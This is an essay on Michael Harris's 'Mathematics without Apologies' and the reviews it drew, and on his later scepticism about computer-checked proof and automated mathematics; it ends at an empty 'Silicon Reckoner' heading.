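# Michael Harris's "Mathematics without Apologies" (2015) and his later critique of AI in mathematics

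## Harris, Hardy and the usual defences of pure mathematics

Michael Harris is an American number theorist, a professor at Columbia University and emeritus professor at Université Paris Cité. In *Mathematics without Apologies* (Princeton University Press, January 2015), he asks why people do pure mathematics. He rejects mathematicians' usual answers that it is useful, that it delivers certain truth, and that it is beautiful. Since 2021 he has also written a newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, about the drive to automate mathematical work.

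Harris took his doctorate at Harvard in 1977, taught at Brandeis University until 1994, then moved to Paris, and joined Columbia in 2013. His best-known theorem, which he proved with Richard Taylor and published in 2001, is the local Langlands conjecture for GL(n). For number systems built around a single prime, it matches a list describing the symmetries of polynomial equations with a list describing the ways a group of n-by-n matrices can act. Calvin Jongsma's 2016 review, *Mathematics Without Apologies*, notes that Harris had already addressed the book's question in "Why Mathematics?", a twelve-page essay he wrote for the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics* in 2008.

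### Proof, and what a computer can check

Pure mathematics is mathematics not designed to solve a particular practical problem. Its main product is the theorem, which is a statement with a proof. A proof is an argument that derives the statement from agreed assumptions by steps that allow no exceptions.

Euclid's theorem on prime numbers is a good small specimen. A prime is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. Euclid proved that the primes never run out. Suppose they did, and that P were the last one. Multiply all the primes from 2 up to P together, add 1, and call the result Q. Dividing Q by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has some prime divisor. The list must therefore have missed a prime, and the supposition was false. (Q need not be prime itself. If P is 13, Q is 30,031,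 which is 59 times 509.)

That paragraph can satisfy a mathematician, but a program that checks proofs needs much more detail. Formalization means writing a proof in a symbolic language so exact that a computer can check every step. People write and check such proofs in software called a proof assistant, such as Lean. In Lean, one would state Euclid's theorem roughly as "for every natural number n there is a prime p at least as large as n". The user then supplies, or fetches from a library of earlier results, the facts left unproved in that paragraph, for example that every number above 1 has a prime divisor, or that a number dividing both Q and Q − 1 must divide 1. The software rejects any step that does not follow by the rules, but it does not assess whether the theorem was worth proving.

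### Hardy's defence

The Cambridge number theorist G. H. Hardy took up that last question in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), where he gave Euclid's proof as one of his two examples of first-rate mathematics. "Apology" here has its old meaning of a defence. Hardy was past sixty, a war had begun, and he believed his creative life was over.

Hardy separates the question of whether the work is worth doing from the question of why a person does it. He thinks the motives are curiosity, professional pride, and ambition, in which he includes the wish for reputation and even money. He says he would not believe a mathematician who claimed to work mainly for the good of humanity. On the question of worth, he argues that a mathematician makes patterns out of ideas, as a painter makes them out of shapes and colours, and that "Beauty is the first test". But beauty alone is not enough. A chess problem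 can be beautiful, but its ideas do not connect to anything outside chess, whereas a serious theorem connects ideas that matter across much of mathematics. He attributes the beauty of Euclid's argument to unexpectedness, inevitability and economy, because the tools are childishly simple, the result reaches very far, and the conclusion is inescapable.

For Hardy, mathematics is useful if it adds to people's material well-being and comfort. He considers school mathematics, calculus and whatever else a good engineer needs useful but rather dull. The "real" mathematics of Fermat or Riemann is almost wholly useless by this standard. An engineer who works to ten significant figures, for example, can get by with the primes below a billion. Hardy finds it consoling that useless work is also harmless. He wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity.

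Jim Holt, in his 2015 review for The New York Review of Books, describes Hardy as revelling in the uselessness of his field. Hardy is more guarded in his own essay, where he calls it a misconception that mathematicians glory in being useless, says that none would be foolish enough to regret an honourable application, and allows that the situation may change with time.

Harris treats Hardy's essay as a document of its period. According to Jeremy Scott Case, who reviewed the book in Christian Scholar's Review, Harris traces Hardy's reasoning to the philosopher G. E. Moore and the Bloomsbury circle. Moore's ethics made room for something as useless as pure mathematics, provided that one could present it as a source of aesthetic enjoyment. Tony Mann, in his 2015 review *Mathematics without Apologies*, calls Harris's examination "ruthless". Like most reviewers, Mann takes the title as an allusion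 to Hardy. It plainly is one, but Harris said in a 2017 footnote that he had intended neither homage nor challenge. The remark fits the book, in which Harris, unlike Hardy, declines to offer a justification until it is clearer what mathematicians are actually doing.

### How the book is built

Harris approaches this indirectly. The book has three parts and ten numbered chapters, according to the contents list in Mark Hunacek's 2015 review, *Mathematics without Apologies*. After a short introduction, Harris describes how a mathematician acquires standing (chapter 2), takes up the usual defences in "Not Merely Good, True, and Beautiful" (chapter 3), and turns to money (chapter 4) and then, in a "bonus" chapter, to the novels of Thomas Pynchon. The middle part covers mathematicians in film, the foundations of mathematics, and what mathematicians mean when they call something a trick. In the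 last part, Harris recounts a dream that set off a piece of his research and returns to Hardy in chapter 10, "No Apologies". The 2017 paperback adds a preface, partly a reply to reviewers.

Five dialogues, numbered α, β, β.5, γ and δ, appear between these chapters under the title "How to Explain Number Theory at a Dinner Party". An actress at a real dinner had asked Harris what he did in number theory. He replied briefly, and the dialogues contain the answer he thought he should have given. They start with the definition of a prime and end with the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which Harris, quoted by Holt, called "the guiding problem for the first part of my career". The conjecture concerns equations such as y² = x³ − x and y² = x³ − 25x. In whole numbers or fractions, the first has just three solutions, all with y = 0, while the second has infinitely many, including x = −4, y =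 6. No simple method is known for telling in general whether such an equation has finitely or infinitely many solutions.

### Useful to whom?

In the title of chapter 3, "Good" stands for usefulness. The historian Steven Shapin nicknamed the standard defence the Golden Goose argument: society should fund pure research because it occasionally produces something of great practical value. Abraham Flexner, who founded the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made the case in a 1939 magazine article, "The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge". Hardy's own field, number theory, has since become the favourite example because public-key cryptography rests on it. Public-key cryptography lets a customer send an encrypted card number to an online shop although the two have never exchanged a secret key. The best-known scheme relies on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product.

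Harris does not deny that pure mathematics produces useful applications, but he says they are not why anyone pursues it. In a sentence that both Holt and Case quote, he calls it "not only dishonest but also self-defeating" to pretend that potential applications motivate research in pure mathematics. Case explains that the pretence is self-defeating because attention to applications hampers the research, weakens the researcher's motivation and raises ethical problems.

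Harris's objection about motive proves less than it may seem to, because the Golden Goose argument does not require mathematicians to care about applications. Flexner was praising useful results that nobody had set out to find, and Hardy pointed out that a physiologist's work helps humanity whatever the physiologist's motives. A government could consistently fund number theory for its by-products, knowing that number theorists are indifferent to them. The objection does count against mathematicians who claim to care about applications in order to get grants. Jongsma adds that the argument has a practical weakness, since no one can guarantee that a given theory will ever produce anything useful.

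Harris's better argument is about the word "useful". In chapter 10 he calls it "a marker to divide its users", because people in different social positions want very different things and each group applies the word to what it wants. To call a piece of mathematics useful is therefore to take a side, usually without saying so. Hardy similarly wrote in 1915 that people call a science useful if its development tends to widen existing inequalities of wealth, or more directly promotes the destruction of human life. By 1940 he was excusing the line as "a conscious rhetorical flourish". Harris revives the part about wealth in a passage quoted in the blog post *Mathematics again* (2017).

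Cryptography shows what he means. It made Amazon possible by making online payment safe. Shoppers benefited, but Harris observes that Amazon destroyed the corner bookshop in America, though not in France, where the law forbids online sellers to ship discounted books free. The mathematics that hides a message from thieves also presumably serves the spying of the US National Security Agency, as Avner Ash remarks in his review for Harvard Magazine. Harris also gives the example of fossil fuels. Mathematics that helps a company find and pump oil benefits the company and motorists, but harms people whose homes a hotter climate will flood.

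His longest example is finance, the subject of chapter 4, "Megaloprepeia", which is Greek for magnificence, the virtue of spending large sums well. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share or a bundle of mortgages. Mathematically trained analysts known as quants build the models that banks use to price these contracts. Before the crash of 2008, models of mortgage bundles badly understated the chance that many borrowers would default together. Case summarises Harris's account as saying that people misunderstood the models, behaved unethically, or both. The chapter's treatment of the quants' guilt is second-hand. Jongsma reports that someone warned Harris against indicting them, and Harris set out the charges as the mathematical press had described them.

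Harris's case is stronger on what money from finance did inside universities. Holt quotes him on a colleague's boast that Columbia's programme in mathematical finance was paying for lavish daily spreads of fruit, cheese and brownies, while other departments, including his own in Paris, could offer their graduate students a few teabags and some cookies. At the École Polytechnique, one of France's most selective schools, 70 per cent of the mathematics students hoped for careers in finance. Mathematics was for once producing its promised practical returns on time, but mathematicians lost professional autonomy, meaning that they no longer answered only to one another for what they studied and how they judged it.

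Harris gives a half-joking answer to a government minister who asks why the state should pay. Universities need mathematicians to teach the skills that a technological society relies on, and to teach the calculus courses that "crush the dreams of superfluous applicants" to medical school. Teaching is useful, so the joke includes a real concession, but it leaves research without a defence of that kind. Hardy divided the subject in a similar way, with the public getting its value from the elementary part.

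### Certainty

A mathematician might reply that research yields certain and timeless truths of a kind found nowhere else. Harris has two objections. The first is that the certainty is less simple than it sounds. Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, but with a different axiom about parallel lines, equally strict reasoning gives a different sum. Is the theorem true, then, or does it only follow from assumptions that somebody chose? The logician Kurt Gödel also showed, roughly speaking, that mathematics can never prove its own consistency. Proofs also give individual mathematicians less assurance than outsiders suppose because, according to Case's account of Harris's view, many have become too elaborate for one person to understand fully.

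Harris's other objection, which matters more to him, is that mathematicians do not spend their days worrying about any of this, though they argued about it fiercely in the 1920s. Holt retells a joke that the working mathematician now believes on weekdays in a mathematical reality independent of the mind, and on Sundays that mathematics is all a game with symbols. The work is the same either way. Harris says in chapter 7 that mathematicians are mostly looking for concepts they do not have yet, and that they treat the ones they have as "avatars", or shadows, of the ones they are looking for. An earlier example is the way nineteenth-century geometers counted the holes in a surface. In the 1920s Emmy Noether pointed out that this count was the shadow of a richer algebraic object, a group, and topologists have worked with the group ever since. Her colleagues already had correct counts, and they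 gained a new concept from her.

On Harris's account, a proof confirms an intuition, and a result still does not count without one. He claims that mathematical work requires certainty but that certainty is a poor description of its aim, a distinction that also affects the book's few remarks on machines. As Ash says, Harris is "somewhat vague" about whether mathematics is ultimately true.

### Internal goods and the Faustian bargain

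Harris regards the remaining defence, beauty, as a respectable name for pleasure. To explain why a pleasure should deserve respect, he borrows a distinction from *After Virtue* (1981) by the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. MacIntyre imagines an adult who gets a child to play chess by offering candy. As long as the child plays only for the candy, cheating makes sense. Later, the child may come to want what chess itself offers, and a child who cheats then cheats only themselves. Candy is an external good, like money, status and fame among adults, because there are always other ways to get it. Internal goods can be had only by taking part in the practice, or one very like it. *Missing the point?* (2026) suggests a certain tactical awareness and a particular strategic imagination as internal goods of chess.

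The usual defences of mathematics appeal to either external or internal goods. Useful by-products are external goods, and a funder who could get them more cheaply elsewhere would have no reason to keep paying mathematicians. The goods that keep people in the subject are internal to it and hard to see from outside. *Mathematics without apologies*, a review in the University of Hertfordshire's archive, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which mathematicians are offered a pill that would give them the same pleasure without the mathematics. They would presumably turn it down, so the pleasure is a response to something good in the activity and more than a private thrill.

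Harris argues that none of this helps in a funding application, so mathematicians talk about something else. In the 2015 preface he lists what they promise, the golden geese, the immutable truths and the ineffable beauty, and concludes, "We collude in the misrepresentation of our values and our intentions." He calls the arrangement a "Faustian" bargain, in which funders supply salaries and time and mathematicians give a false account of why they work in return. The Hertfordshire review describes the result as estrangement from oneself, since a person who routinely misstates the deepest motive of their life's work becomes distant from it.

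The charge assumes that mathematicians know better, and the same reviewer observes that those who have always meant what they said may be offended by it. A number theorist who sincerely believes in the golden goose has made no pact and is at worst mistaken. Harris is most persuasive about the stock phrases mathematicians use in grant proposals and press conferences, and much less persuasive about what particular people believe when they use them.

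Harris is also aware that an honest account might not persuade anyone to pay. At the end of the last dinner-party dialogue, the number theorist suggests that theatre audiences come to watch an actress care about Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. The performing artist replies that audiences want to care about Nora themselves, and asks whether readers are supposed to pick up a book just to watch mathematicians care about the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. The number theorist can only answer that "it's no small thing to be able to care about something like that".

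## Pleasure, charisma and freedom, and what reviewers objected to

Harris's short answer, quoted by Ash, is that mathematicians do mathematics "because it gives us pleasure". In a passage that Holt quotes, Harris writes that outside the field "it's considered poor form to admit that we are motivated by pleasure", and that talk of aesthetics reconciles this motive with what Bertrand Russell called a "lofty habit of mind". A mathematician who tells a funding committee that a proof is beautiful seems to be judging the proof rather than reporting their own enjoyment.

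In the 2015 preface, Harris describes the pleasure that motivates mathematicians as "of an elusive, but nevertheless specific kind", which distinguishes it from simple enjoyment such as a taste for chocolate. The philosopher Brendan Larvor (2015), in *Review of 'Mathematics Without Apologies'*, illustrates the difference with a pill that would make people feel they had understood the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture without improving their understanding of it. Mathematicians would presumably turn it down. On this reading, they want the understanding, and the pleasure is how it feels to get it.

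### The relaxed field

Harris says this pleasure belongs to a "relaxed field", an activity free of the usual pressures of material gain and productivity. The term comes from the study of animals. In *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005), the psychologist Gordon Burghardt gives five tests for whether an animal is playing. One is that the animal is in a relaxed field, meaning it is fed, healthy and under no immediate threat.

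Harris took the idea from the sociologist Robert Bellah, who had applied it to people in *Religion in Human Evolution* (2011). Bellah wanted to trace religion back into the biological past, and recalled on The Immanent Frame, a website about religion and society, that he had to learn a lot of biology late in life to do it. Animal play became important to his argument. Charles Mathewes, in a review excerpted in The Dish's *The Purpose Of Play* (2012), explains that Bellah thought religions arose partly from the need to hold groups together for war and social order, and partly from play.

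Harris also borrows Bellah's phrase "powerful beings", which referred to the spirits and ancestors whom people deal with in tribal ritual. Harris describes mathematicians, in words that Ash quotes, as "freely choosing a tradition to which to adapt". He says they serve neither "the Powerful Beings of market rationality" nor metaphysical ones of their own invention, which presumably include Truth with a capital T.

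Play in a relaxed field depends on someone else's support. In the original setting, the cat can play because somebody has fed it. Mathematicians likewise rely on salaries and, as Larvor points out, normally do their research at someone else's expense. Harris's concept therefore already raises the question of why a funder should pay for mathematicians to play.

### Why solved problems lose their appeal

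Unlike players of most games, mathematicians inherit a tradition of problems, many of which nobody yet understands. Harris holds that mathematics gets its meaning from this tradition and needs no other source. According to Larvor, Harris insists that solved problems and proven theorems do not offer the pleasure for which mathematicians work. Holt quotes Harris's line "Every veil lifted only reveals another veil" and connects it with what the French number theorist André Weil described as a cycle of knowledge and indifference.

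The aftermath of Fermat's Last Theorem is a good example. In 1994 Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, which had been open for more than 350 years. He did it by showing that a large class of elliptic curves (the equations of the dinner-party dialogues) are linked to objects called modular forms. Number theorists celebrated, then went to work on the curves Wiles had left out, and by 2001 four of them had proved the same link for all the rest.

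The same preference explains why Harris spends a chapter on what mathematicians call tricks. In logic, any correct argument is as good as any other, but mathematicians do not treat them alike. Ash describes a trick as a surprising argument that goes "from peak to peak" and avoids a deeper study of the terrain below. For example, if two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. Every domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. This short argument settles the question, but it gives little idea of which other shapes dominoes can cover. Harris says he has used his own "tensor product trick" to solve problems in at least three completely different settings.

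If only the current frontier of mathematics provides this pleasure, then, as Larvor observes, only professionals can have it, and the taxpayers who support their work cannot. The number theorist at the dinner party can fully explain Euclid's theorem to the actress, but that theorem is not what motivates number theorists.

### Charisma and autonomy

Mathematicians also want standing, which is the subject of Harris's chapter 2, "How I Acquired Charisma". The sociologist Max Weber used "charisma" for the exceptional personal authority of a prophet or a war leader. Such authority disappears with the person unless followers attach it to an office, as a church does when it ordains priests. Weber called this routinization, and Harris says something similar happens in mathematics. He writes that tenure at Brandeis, which he received at 27, "ratified my permanent admission to the community of mathematicians",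 and with the post he acquired its routinized charisma. The privileges he lists include invitations to research centres in Princeton, Paris and Mumbai and to the conference centre at Oberwolfach in the Black Forest.

Some reviewers took charisma to mean something rarer than Harris intended. Ash associates it with the "giants" who shape the subject, and Mann with people whose peers credit them with significant breakthroughs. In the preface to the 2017 paperback, Harris says he meant the standing that a normal career confers. The passage about tenure supports him, but he had encouraged the misunderstanding by writing of a "charisma ladder", on which his research dream moved him up a few rungs, and by calling David Hilbert and Henri Poincaré "supergiants".

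In *To Infinities & Beyond*, Rée retells a story from early in the book, in which an academic adviser at Princeton told the sixteen-year-old Harris, "You want to be the world's greatest mathematician." Harris was astonished that the man could tell. He later decided that such ambition was essential to the field rather than a private fantasy. According to Ash, Harris wonders in the chapter about his dream whether envy motivated three months of his research.

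Pleasure is therefore at most part of the motive. Larvor notices anxiety about status both in Harris's book and in *Birth of a Theorem*, the French mathematician Cédric Villani's memoir, and remarks that the field may be relaxed but the mathematicians are not. He does not think this weakens Harris's claim that there is something bogus in the talk of utility, truth and beauty. That seems right, but the anxiety does weaken the claim that mathematicians do mathematics for pleasure, because standing, much like fame, is an external good that people compete for.

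The two motives can coexist as long as other mathematicians award standing for work they are able to judge, because an ambitious person then has to produce what the practice itself values. If a bank or a ministry awards it, an ambitious person has reason to aim at something else. The whole account therefore depends on professional autonomy. Jongsma summarises chapter 10 as describing a free creative activity, subject only to the social constraints of a tradition and, eventually, to consistency and proof. This freedom belongs to the profession more than to each member of it. A graduate student looking for a job has to please more senior people, and is in a relaxed field only some of the time.

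### Style and self-regard

The book won the Association of American Publishers' 2016 PROSE Award in mathematics, and most reviewers liked it. Amir Alexander, in Nature, called it "a kaleidoscope of philosophical, sociological, historical and literary perspectives". Rée found it "relaxed and illuminating". Peter Woit (2015), in a post on the blog Not Even Wrong also titled *Mathematics Without Apologies*, wrote that he had folded down the corners of so many pages worth discussing that he would have had to reread nearly the whole book. Larvor described Harris as "a Parisian intellectual" who argues by telling stories and placing things side by side, and who does it rather well.

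Hunacek found the same manner opaque. He did not know the term "Weberian ideal type" when he read it in the preface, and the paragraph he was referred to in chapter 2 did not help. He thought the editor must have given up. The reviewer for the New York Journal of Books gave up on the book at the end of chapter 6. Even Ash calls the writing choppy at times and expects the chapter on the dream to be "mostly like white noise" for many readers. But Mann found that chapter the most riveting in the book, although he knew neither the mathematics nor the people.

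Harris replied within weeks of publication, in a Q&A for his publisher that Woit quotes. He said he had chosen to allude to controversies "only obliquely" and accepted the risk of disorienting readers by not telling them what to think. This defends his reticence but not the density of his writing. An author can withhold a verdict on Weber and still explain in a clause what an ideal type is (a deliberately simplified model of a kind of person or institution, used for comparison with real ones).

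Harris uses the ideal type to answer a more serious complaint, that he is pleased with himself. He writes that the "I" of chapter 2 is hypothetical, a specimen of the mathematician with a certain degree of routinized charisma. Hunacek was not persuaded. The list of invitations opens several pages about Harris's accomplishments, and Hunacek thought that denying one is bragging hardly excuses appearing to brag. He feared that such books would lower the public's regard for universities, at a time when a North Carolina legislator had proposed making all state university faculty teach eight classes a year.

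Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, is harsher still. In his *Review of Mathematics without Apologies* for SIAM News, he writes that he cannot remember when he last read a book so self-satisfied. He allows that the list of invitations is presumably tongue-in-cheek, "or at least Harris has convinced himself that it is". Harris is joking, since he also says that his modest charisma entitles him to publish whatever nonsense comes into his head, but the list still tells readers how often he is invited.

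### Are mathematicians special?

Besides the tone, Davis objects to Harris's portrayal of mathematics as exceptional. Harris reports with approval a film director's remark that mathematics is one of the last areas where there is genuine passion, and he calls it "one of the few remaining human activities not driven by commercial considerations". Davis, who has known a fair number of mathematicians, finds them no more passionate or hard-working than the historians, librarians, violin makers and rock gardeners he has known. He considers the rock gardeners the most passionate of these.

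Davis relies only on the people he knows, but so does the director. Harris can drop the comparison without weakening his account of motive, because mathematics can have its own internal goods whether or not gardening does. MacIntyre's distinction applies to any sufficiently deep practice. But Harris then can't treat mathematics as a rare refuge from commerce. His own chapter on finance, with its lavish buffets and students headed for jobs at banks, already makes that hard to believe.

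Davis also disputes Harris's use of a 1751 pamphlet to present eighteenth-century mathematics students at Cambridge as objects of romantic interest. He replies that the pamphlet is a satire and that the passage means the students visited brothels. He is right to distrust a satire as evidence, but the brothels are his own inference. The lines he quotes mention young women who sewed the students' collars or kept the bar at a tavern or coffee-house.

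Holt objects to what Harris says about philosophers. Harris contrasts the philosophy of small-m mathematics, which starts from what mathematicians do, with a philosophy of capital-M Mathematics that he calls "a purely hypothetical subject invented by philosophers". Holt answers that mathematicians invented much of it. Hilbert originated formalism, which treats higher mathematics as a game with symbols. Poincaré, Hermann Weyl and L. E. J. Brouwer were behind intuitionism, the view that mathematical objects are constructions of the mind. Kurt Gödel championed the opposite view, that they exist independently of us. The dispute was also about practice, because these mathematicians disagreed over which proofs to accept and which uses of infinity to permit.

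Holt's correction is right about the history. Months before Holt's review, Harris had said in the publisher's questions and answers that such controversies "miss the features that make it really interesting to be a mathematician". That may well be true of mathematicians now. Holt himself says that the sense of crisis has receded, and Jongsma notes that philosophers such as Imre Lakatos and David Corfield had already begun studying mathematical practice, as Harris recommends.

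### Who should pay for the pleasure?

Davis's most important objection concerns money. On page 70 Harris asks why it should be a matter of general interest that a small group of people work at the limit of their creative power on something they enjoy. He says that, taken at face value, the question "answers itself", because if the public interest means anything, it must include making work "a source of pleasure for as many people as possible". Harris is discussing philosophy here, but Davis takes the passage to cover mathematics too. In Holt's review the same question leads into Harris's half-joking reply to a government minister about teaching calculus, which supports Davis's reading. Davis probably replaced that reply with an ellipsis when he quoted the passage. If so, Harris gave the minister a slightly fuller answer than Davis's quotation shows.

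Davis asks whether algebraic number theory is the best use of limited public money if the aim is to increase the pleasure that people get from their work. The same funds might do more good by improving the conditions of migrant workers or of people who pack boxes in Amazon's warehouses. He also argues that Harris asks how to think about mathematics but never how a government should spend, which is the problem that Harris's "philistines" in office have to solve.

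Davis's other argument is about scale. In 2015 the mathematics division of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic science, had a budget of $224 million, while the entire National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which supports history, literature, philosophy and more, had $167.5 million. Historians also enjoy their work, so if creative pleasure is the reason to fund mathematics, Davis says, mathematics should get money on the scale of the humanities. Anyone who wants it to get more, on his argument, has to show that it serves the public in some way the humanities do not.

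Pure mathematics receives only part of the $224 million, because the NSF division also funds statistics and applied mathematics. This doesn't affect the logic, because a defence that applies equally to two fields cannot justify funding one more than the other, and Harris has already given up the Golden Goose argument that could have distinguished them.

The warehouse argument is weaker. Conditions in a warehouse depend mostly on labour law and on what the employer can get away with, and cancelling grants to number theorists would not change either. Harris's principle can also be read as a demand on behalf of the warehouse workers. In a passage that Ash quotes, he describes mathematics as "a way of expanding the relaxed field", which suggests that more people ought to have the kind of work mathematicians have. Page 70 makes better sense this way than as a plea for grants. But Harris does not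 explain how proving theorems would extend the relaxed field to warehouse workers, rather than only benefiting people who already have pleasant jobs.

Harris responded to reviews in the 2017 preface, without naming them. He says that he claims no entitlement to funds. He regrets having neglected cooperation, although the chapter on the dream is full of conversations, e-mails and seminars. This regret partly answers Mann, who did not recognise such intense concern with rank in his own less rarefied part of mathematics and wondered whether competitiveness helped to explain the lack of women at the top. Harris also says that the freedom to do what one wants carries an ethical duty.

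This reply answers Davis's charge of complacency better than it answers his argument. Someone who claims no entitlement is not demanding that taxpayers support a privileged hobby. But on page 70 Harris did more than describe a motive. He wrote that pleasant work is a public good and that the question of why anyone should support it answers itself. Davis showed that it does not, because other people's work has a claim to support on the same principle. By withdrawing the claim to funds, Harris concedes that point without replacing the argument. The ethical duty concerns how mathematicians who already have the freedom use it and whom they agree to serve, but it gives the minister no reason to fund that freedom.

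## Machines in the book and the dispute over computer-checked proof, 2015 to 2022

Harris says little about machines in the 2015 book, but he is uneasy about them. In the introduction he imagines markets saturated by "inexpensive mechanical surrogate mathematicians" and questions the future of mathematics as a human activity. This worry is consistent with his objection to the Golden Goose argument, since machines might one day supply the useful by-products of mathematics more cheaply.

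Harris returned to machines in his discussion of tricks. The American Mathematical Society tells authors to leave out any routine computation, which it defines as one that needs no unexpected trick. Harris predicted that automatic proof checkers would force the society to reverse this advice. Authors would have to spell out every routine step for an "expert system gatekeeper" that had no instructions for telling routine steps from tricky ones. Later generations would then regard the idea of a trick as a passing feature of "the mathematics of the human period".

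He was thinking of Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Voevodsky found an error in one of his own proofs in 1999 and campaigned for computer checking until his death in 2017. In *The Central Dogma of Mathematical Formalism*, published in Silicon Reckoner, Harris recalls hearing him predict in 2011 that within five years no serious journal would accept a paper without a formal verification, which did not happen.

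### Shulman's reply

The mathematician Mike Shulman, who used proof assistants, came across the passage on tricks in May 2015, after a discussion with Harris on the book's blog. In *The Revolution Will Not Be Formalized*, Shulman (2015) replied that almost nothing in the passage was true. He argued that the computer needs the routine steps, but an author can still leave them out of the version for human readers, even when both versions come from a single file. Routine steps are also the easiest to automate, so authors might eventually not have to write them out for the computer either.

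Shulman is right about this. Harris had confused the file that an author gives to the checker with the article that people read. In the proof that dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing, the trick is to colour the squares, and the routine part is to confirm that a domino always covers one square of each colour. A program can check all 108 places where a domino can lie on that board in an instant, and the published article would still just say "colour the squares".

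Harris had a better argument about labour, which he did not make there. Shulman himself wrote that verifying a proof by computer usually took far more work than writing it on paper, and that for an everyday proof the benefit did not yet justify the time. He guessed that verifying all of mathematics by computer would take about a hundred years, if it ever happened. But Harris overlooked a reason to check routine steps. A commenter who signed as Gershom B. pointed out that these steps are probably the most likely to be wrong. Shulman began to write a rebuttal, then remembered that people sometimes compute things without knowing the answer in advance, and that an error in such a computation can invalidate a conceptual result.

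Gershom B. also objected, as Harris later recalled, that programming and computer science are "extremely playful disciplines". This matters more to the book than Shulman's correction, because Harris had defended mathematics as play in a relaxed field. Harris conceded the point in August 2021 and added that he had reliable reports that formalizing was "really good fun". He said he objected to the rhetoric about mechanization, and he wondered whether the machines would ever find checking a proof playful.

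### The logic of the market

In 2020 the journalist Stephen Ornes phoned Harris for an article about automating mathematics. Harris tells the story in Silicon Reckoner's *Replies to my fan mail*, from early 2022. He did not want to be the token sceptic, so he agreed to be quoted only if the article included a sentence stating that pure mathematicians value their work because it gives them an understanding whose worth is "not determined by the logic of the market". The sentence was in the last draft Harris saw, but the magazine cut it before publication.

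Quanta Magazine's *How Close Are Computers to Automating Mathematical Reasoning* appeared that August and ends with Harris saying, "Even if computers understand, they don't understand in a human way." He complained that this was a vacuous remark from a round-table discussion, taken out of context. The article also quotes him as saying that by the time he had put a question into a form the technology could handle, he would have solved it himself. When a subscriber to a logicians' mailing list called that remark ridiculous, Sanders (2021), in *Interesting article on progress in automated reasoning*, defended it as reasonable for someone who wants to formalize a subject like analysis and is not used to serious programming. They were arguing about convenience, which better software can improve, while the missing sentence concerned something it would not change.

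In that sentence, Harris wrongly spoke for all mathematicians. Filippo Nuccio, a Lean user, raised this objection in August 2021, but Harris had already made it himself on his blog in September 2020, calling the sentence an "abusive and rather underhanded implicit definition of the pure mathematician". He still thought it held more than a kernel of truth, and he used it again that autumn in *Can mathematics be done by machine?* (2020), his slides for a university course.

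Harris's core argument is that understanding a proof is an internal good in MacIntyre's sense, which no market can sell. It doesn't follow that every pure mathematician values the work for that reason, since someone who mainly wants a prize is still a mathematician. Harris also overgeneralized in the book when he wrote that "we" collude in misrepresenting our values. Markets can also affect how many people are paid to pursue understanding without changing its worth.

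### Who decides, and who checks

Harris gave the talk *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied?* in January 2021 (Harris 2021). "Unaccompanied" here means without "a mechanical seal of approval". Harris promised to try not to answer the question, and wanted to bring out what a person must already believe in order to ask it. He asked whether mathematics is a means to an end, which a competent machine could achieve as well as a human being or better, and if so, what the end is. The alternative he raised was that people pursue mathematics for its own sake, and he asked whether a machine could ever share in whatever makes it worth pursuing. He quoted the Victorian critic John Ruskin, who held that the right question to ask about a carved ornament was whether the carver was happy while making it.

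Mathematics can be both, however, as one of Harris's own examples from the 2020 course shows. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem starts from an earlier result, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles took on trust because experts had checked it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, understands every other step of the proof. He asked whether anyone could reconstruct that step from the written literature without the experts' help. A mathematician who works purely for the pleasure of understanding still uses other people's theorems as means, and has good reason to want them to be correct.

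Harris then turned to the word "permitted", which raises the question of who would make machine checking compulsory. His precedent was LaTeX, the typesetting system mathematicians now use for their papers. Professional technical typists used to prepare the papers. Publishers seem to have decided to end that arrangement, the leaders of the profession went along, and the typists disappeared while authors took on their work. Harris expected compulsory formalization to follow the same pattern, with more work for authors and less skilled work for referees.

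An older example from the 2020 slides makes the fear of deskilling more concrete. The French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided the work of computing a large set of logarithm tables among three levels of people. A few distinguished mathematicians worked at the top, "algebraists" in the middle turned their formulas into simple instructions, and seventy or eighty workers at the bottom only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, saw that a machine could replace the bottom level. Harris asked which level today's distinguished mathematicians expected to occupy once machines did research.

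Many people who favour machine checking want it to change refereeing. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, told Quanta Magazine that he could imagine journals accepting only papers that had passed an automatic checker. Others hope it will spare referees a tedious job and let them concentrate on whether a result is interesting. Shulman added that someone would still have to confirm that the formal version proves what the paper claims. Harris worried that nobody except the author and the machine would then need to understand the proof. Buzzard had remarked that most of us do not know how our telephones work. But people want a telephone for what it does, whereas Harris quoted the mathematician Michael Atiyah's description of a proof as "the check that I have understood".

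The strongest case for computer-checked proof is a proof that referees could not fully check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof depended on a huge amount of computation. In *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, Avigad recounts that the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* took more than four years to begin work in earnest and warned that they could not vouch for the code. They ended up 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct. Hales therefore organised a formal proof in which a computer checked every step, and he and Ferguson found hundreds of errors in the original along the way.

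Formalization didn't take understanding away from anyone in that case, because no referee had been able to provide it. Harris's worry applies better to an ordinary paper, where the referee may be the only person besides the author who ever goes through the whole argument. An editor could still ask referees to do so after a computer had verified the proof, but in 2021 nobody had the experience to know whether busy referees would take the trouble.

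### Silicon Reckoner

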